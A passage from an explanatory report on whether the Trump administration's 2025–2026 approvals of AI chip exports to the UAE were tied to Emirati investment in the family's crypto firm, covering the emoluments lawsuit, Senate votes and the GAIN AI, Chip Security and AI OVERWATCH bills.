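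The federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, does not apply to Trump because § 202(c) excludes the president and vice president from the officials it covers. The bribery laws that Merkley and Warren mentioned require proof of a corrupt exchange, and whether there was one is in doubt.

### The emoluments lawsuit

The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause is the rule that most closely fits Trump's position. It forbids federal officeholders from accepting gifts, payments or other benefits from a foreign state without Congress's consent, and it does not require proof that the official gave anything in return.

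On 22 October 2026 J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder of the stablecoin company Circle, sued Trump, Witkoff and World Liberty in federal court in Washington over both transactions. Esposito (2026) writes in *Trump Humiliated in Bombshell Crypto Lawsuit* that a cryptocurrency company sued Trump, but Circle says it did not start, approve or take part in the case (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). Greenberg wants the court to declare Trump's profits unconstitutional, recover the money and make Trump disclose any other foreign payments he has received through cryptocurrency.

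The suit faces several difficulties. Aryam signed before Trump took office, so Greenberg relies on money that reached Trump afterwards. The court would have to decide whether a company backed by Tahnoon counts as a foreign state, a question that is easier to answer for MGX, which the Emirati government created. It would also have to decide whether the clause covers profits from an ordinary business deal. *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* (2026), by the watchdog group CREW, takes the broad view that it does. CREW sued Trump on this ground in his first term and won rulings from two appeals courts, but the Supreme Court dismissed the cases as moot after he left office, without settling the point.

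Greenberg must also show that Circle lost business, and it lost none if MGX would otherwise have paid in dirhams, as World Liberty's lawyers said in 2025. The earlier report that MGX was paying in cryptocurrency supports Greenberg's argument, although MGX might have chosen a competitor of World Liberty other than Circle.

### Whether there was a trade

The White House denies any connection between the deals. Its counsel, David Warrington, said in February 2026 that Trump had no part in business deals that would bear on his constitutional duties, and that Witkoff stayed out of official matters that could affect his own finances. Wachsman called any claim that the investment was connected to the chip decisions "100% false". White House spokespeople have also said that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children. The trust keeps him out of the management of the business, but he still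 receives profits from it, which appear as income on his disclosure report.

In November 2026 Trump confirmed that he co-owned World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its Emirati-linked investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). If he meant that he did not know of their stake when he made the 2025 chip decisions, no public evidence contradicts him. It is much harder to believe that he still knew nothing in November 2026, nine months after his own counsel had answered questions about it. Not knowing about the stake would also be no defence on the Binance payment, which World Liberty had announced two weeks before his visit to Abu Dhabi.

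The Times found overlapping people and dates but no direct evidence that anyone had exchanged chips for money. It published this four months before the Journal revealed the stake, so the finding applies only to any link between the chips and the Binance payment. The stake makes the conflict of interest much more serious, but it is not direct evidence of an agreement.

In June 2026 Senate Banking Democrats listed ten policy actions since Trump's return that had benefited the UAE, and said they raised "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Some of the actions support that suggestion much more than others. The November 2025 licence and the clearance to invest in the American chip company Cerebras went directly to G42, which Tahnoon chairs. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule helped buyers in many countries. The SEC dropped the Binance case as part of a general retreat from suing crypto companies,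 and the news report that the Democrats cite called it one of the last such cases. The Democrats count Binance as Emirati because it chose Abu Dhabi as its headquarters in December 2025, after both the SEC's decision and Zhao's pardon. The tenth item, G42's role in a State Department programme on chip security, is an announcement by G42 itself.

A list like this cannot show that the investment was traded for approval of the chip sales, because it includes only decisions that favoured the UAE and omits the six months G42 waited for its first licence. It also doesn't show what the administration would have done without the investment. There were other reasons to approve the sales. Sacks and others wanted American chips to dominate foreign markets, and the UAE had publicly promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

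In November 2025 Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN received permission to buy the same number of chips as the UAE's G42, although no one has shown that Saudi investors held a similar stake in World Liberty. This suggests that a country did not need such a stake to get chips, but the comparison is imperfect because the Trump family also has property ventures in Saudi Arabia. The UAE did much better than Saudi Arabia in July 2026, but by then it had supported the American campaign against Iran. MGX, the company that had used USD1, still needed licences after that change.

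In their letter of 19 May 2025, the eight senators stated that Saudi money had also gone into the family's cryptocurrency. Without better support, this looks like a mistake, because the source they cited concerns an Emirati deal and the June 2026 list of foreign money and favours covers only the UAE. If the claim were true, the comparison would fail.

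## What Democrats tried in Congress through votes, bills and hearings

In 2025 Democrats had no procedure for stopping a chip sale, because the law gave Congress a formal way to object to arms sales but not to export licences for AI chips.

### The missing power over chip licences

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the executive branch must notify Congress before approving a major arms sale, usually 30 days ahead. A senator can respond with a resolution of disapproval, a measure to block the sale, and can force a vote on it even if the majority party's leaders object. The State Department also tells the relevant committees about planned sales in confidence, and it generally waits if a chair or the senior minority member places an informal hold, according to Khawam (2026) in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*.

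Even for arms sales, these powers are limited, because a resolution has to pass both houses and survive a likely veto. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s, and none has blocked a sale.

AI chips come under a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill to let Congress review chip sales to China. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) described this as bringing Congress "one step closer to gaining the authority", which means Congress did not have that authority when Commerce licensed the Gulf sales. Congress could have passed an ordinary law to block those sales, but Republicans controlled both houses and decided which bills reached the floor.

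### The arms sale votes of June 2025

Democrats challenged arms sales as a substitute for challenging the chip deals directly. On 15 May 2025, during Trump's Gulf trip, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sara Jacobs announced resolutions of disapproval against sales to the UAE. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites their announcement.

In the Senate, Chris Murphy forced votes on 11 June on resolutions to block military sales to Qatar and the UAE, though these would not have stopped any chip exports. The Qatari package was worth $1.9 billion and included Reaper drones. The Emirati package consisted of Chinook helicopters, F-16 parts and munitions, and was worth $1.6 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate rejects Democratic resolutions to block Trump's military deals*.

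Murphy admitted that the resolutions were "imperfect vehicles", but argued that a country willing to enrich the president personally should not get business as usual. He wanted a pause in arms sales, not a permanent break with either government. The resolutions covered Qatar because it had offered Trump a luxury jet. On the UAE, he told senators that the Emiratis had invested $2 billion in Trump's crypto business, which is a common misdescription of the Binance payment.

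Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, described that payment more accurately and connected it to the chips by noting that Sheikh Tahnoon chaired both MGX and G42. Van Hollen also opposed the Emirati sale for a reason unrelated to Trump: the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group that the American government had found to be committing genocide in Darfur.

Jim Risch, the Idaho Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that the resolutions turned arms sales to close allies into "partisan politics". He said that Qatar hosted the largest American base in the Middle East and that the UAE had fought alongside American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. These were good reasons to sell the two countries weapons, but Risch did not answer the charge about the crypto payment.

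Both motions failed by 39 votes to 56. Five Democrats voted against both: Chris Coons, Catherine Cortez Masto, Andy Kim, Jacky Rosen and Elissa Slotkin. The Washington Examiner named only four, but the roll calls in the Congressional Record include Rosen. Coons and Slotkin had signed the May letter asking the administration to reconsider the chip deals, so some Democrats who objected to those deals did not oppose the helicopter sale.

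The five did not decide the outcome. With their votes and those of three absent Democrats, Murphy would have had 47, against 51 Republicans.

### Merkley's amendments to the stablecoin bill

Earlier that afternoon, Jeff Merkley had tried to address the conflict of interest more directly. The Senate was debating a bill to regulate stablecoins, and he wanted to add a ban on elected federal officials profiting from them. Other amendments were already pending, so he needed every senator's consent to offer his.

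Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, objected, saying he would not cast aspersions on the president "without any clear evidence that any law has been broken". Merkley then offered a broader amendment that applied to both the executive and legislative branches and also covered meme coins, which he compared to digital baseball cards. He said senators could support it whatever they thought of Trump. Scott objected again, this time without giving a reason.

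Scott's stated reason was weak because the amendments would have set a rule for future conduct. Lawmakers could vote for them without believing that Trump had broken an existing law.

### The GAIN AI Act

Democrats got further with bills aimed at China, because many Republicans supported them. The GAIN AI Act, by Warren and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, turned the Democrats' supply objection into a licensing rule. A company seeking to sell advanced chips to a "country of concern" would have to certify three things:

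- American buyers had been given at least 15 business days to ask for the chips and had received preference.
- The seller had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the sale to cause one.
- Foreign buyers were not getting better prices or terms than American ones.

Commerce would have to refuse any application without the certification.

Whether this rule would have applied to the Gulf depended on the version. The amendment that Banks and Warren submitted to the Senate's defence bill in September 2025, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), covered countries under an American arms embargo. It also covered any country that the director of national intelligence assessed as hosting, or intending to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility. The UAE or Saudi Arabia would have been covered if the director had assessed that it hosted, or intended to host, such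 a facility for China.

The separate bill that the two senators introduced that November dropped this test. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) defines countries of concern as Hong Kong, Macau and the countries in Country Groups D:5 and E, the export-control lists for arms-embargoed and terrorism-related countries. Neither Gulf state is in those groups. Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, nevertheless named the UAE as an example of a country of concern under the act, which does not match the definition in the bill she had co-sponsored.

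Chip buyers and sellers split over the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that the administration thought the act would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned that the certification could damage the global market for American chips.

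On 9 October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*, 2025). The House had passed a version without the act a month earlier, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. In November White House officials asked members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). By 3 December the negotiators had left it out of the final bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) attributed the decision to Nvidia's lobbying.

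A year later the act had not become law, and it was not among the chip bills that congressional leaders had chosen for the next defence bill.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Warren introduced with the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would apply most directly to the Gulf deals. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to any country. The mechanism is meant to let the government check whether someone has illegally moved the chips.

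The mechanism could be software that confirms a chip's location, or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose only one of these, and that periodic audits might give a smuggler time to move evidence. Rehman, who has no legal training, also suspects that industry pressure lengthened the bill's deadlines. The criticism of audits seems sound, since an operator that knows when auditors are coming can prepare.

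The rule would cover exports to every foreign country, including those to G42 and HUMAIN. It also appears to cover unlicensed exports, so it could restore some of the checks that the July 2026 rule removed for G42, though it would do less about remote access.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to filling the legal gap that Democrats faced in 2025, but it covers only sales to American adversaries. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, and his committee approved it the next month by 42 votes to 2. The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence for such a sale, and Congress could block the licence by joint resolution, as it can with arms sales. The department would have to refuse licences for the most powerful chips, including Nvidia's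 best Blackwells.

Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version in April 2026. It kept the 30-day notice but left out the special procedure for blocking a licence. It also required Commerce to certify, among other things, that a sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans.

Both versions name China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and let the secretary of state add other arms-embargoed countries. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) limits the secretary to countries on the Country Group D:5 list as of 1 January 2026, so the UAE and Saudi Arabia could not be added. The bill would still cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in the Gulf, because coverage depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

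The bill would also make some Gulf exports easier. American companies that met security standards could send chips to countries outside the embargoed group without certain licences, provided they kept ownership and control of the hardware. The November GAIN bill had a similar exemption. Taken as written, the three bills would treat buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia as follows:

| Buyer in the Gulf | GAIN AI Act, November 2025 | Chip Security Act, March 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act, April 2026 |
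|---|---|---|---|
| G42 or HUMAIN | Not covered | Security mechanism | Not covered |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Americans get first refusal | Security mechanism | Notice to Congress; no sales of the most powerful chips |
| Approved American cloud company | Some licence requirements lifted | Security mechanism | Some licence requirements lifted |

Sacks opposed AI OVERWATCH, endorsing a social media post that called it an attack on presidential authority. Khawam finds the constitutional objection weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and the president's authority over exports comes largely from statutes. *Say no to veto*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, raised a more practical objection, arguing that letting Congress intervene in individual licences would make the United States an unreliable supplier. Gulf buyers might share that worry, even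 though the bill does not list their countries.

### The defence bill of December 2026

In July 2026 lawmakers moved AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment, towards the next annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. None of the three measures had become law by 5 December, but their prospects were much better than the GAIN AI Act's had been a year earlier.

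Unlike the April bill, the negotiated AI OVERWATCH text described by Faisal would give Congress its 30-day window to block licences and would address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. If the remote use provision survives, it would respond to the Democrats' objection about remote access, even though the bill does not restrict sales to G42 or HUMAIN.

### A resolution of condemnation

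After the Wall Street Journal revealed the Emirati stake in World Liberty, Warren introduced a resolution about the chips themselves. Van Hollen, Kim and Slotkin joined her on 5 February 2026, although Kim and Slotkin had voted against blocking the arms sales in June 2025.

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 598* (2026) has one operative sentence, which "condemns" Trump's decision to allow the chip sales to the UAE and "calls for the reversal of that decision". The resolution would not be binding, because it expresses only the Senate's opinion and goes to neither the House nor the president. Even if all 100 senators had voted for it, the Commerce Department could have kept every licence in force.

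The preamble also refers to "serious corruption underlying those decisions", which treats the disputed link between the investment and the chips as settled. Warren asked the Senate to pass the resolution that day, saying "Congress needs to grow a spine", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). The Senate referred the resolution to Scott's committee.

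### Requests for investigations and hearings

Six days later Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, and 14 House colleagues asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate the chip approvals. The signers included the senior Democrats on the intelligence, armed services and oversight committees. The letter, published by House Oversight Democrats, exaggerated the number of chips approved, but its eight questions do not depend on that number. They ask, among other things:

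- whether Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty influenced the licensing
- whether the decision came from the White House or from Commerce
- whether BIS assessed the security risks before deciding, and whether any officials formally objected
- whether the state, defence and energy departments saw the applications in time, and whether career staff made the final decisions

On 23 June the senior Democrats on five Senate panels asked the panels' Republican chairmen to hold hearings on the Emirati investment. They were Warren (banking), Richard Blumenthal (investigations), Gary Peters (homeland security), Richard Durbin (judiciary) and Ron Wyden (finance). The senators wanted officials to explain under oath what they had known about the payments and when. Their letter was more accurate than the House request because it used the number of chips that Commerce had actually licensed for G42. It also listed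 MGX's purchase of a stake in TikTok in January 2026 among the deals that had followed the investment.

When BIS eased export controls on the UAE in July, Warren said that Lutnick and BIS head Kessler needed to testify about what she called a "corrupt deal".

Lutnick has since agreed to testify about Nvidia to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026). He had backed out of an earlier public hearing. Faisal (2026) reported in *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena on 3 December in case he failed to appear, on a motion by the North Carolina Republican Thom Tillis. The hearing is meant to cover how Nvidia's chips reached China, although Democrats on the committee could also ask about G42.

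### Plans for 2027

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. They will then chair the committees they have been writing to, and will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican agreement.

Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove has made the most specific commitment. In February 2026 her office called her letter to the inspector general "a precursor to an investigation" that she would launch as chair of the House subcommittee on South and Central Asia, which oversees export controls. The letter's questions suggest she would begin by seeking records of who recommended the licences, who objected and who overruled them. Those records would help show whether Commerce followed its normal process or the White House imposed a decision.

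Senate Democrats have not announced a comparable plan, but their letters show that they want to ask about the payments to the Trump and Witkoff families and the July 2026 rule. Warren has also said that Congress should not pass any cryptocurrency legislation unless it stops the president and his family from profiting from crypto.

New Democratic majorities will not be enough to undo the chip decisions by law. Trump could veto a bill restoring the licence requirement for G42, and Democrats would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.
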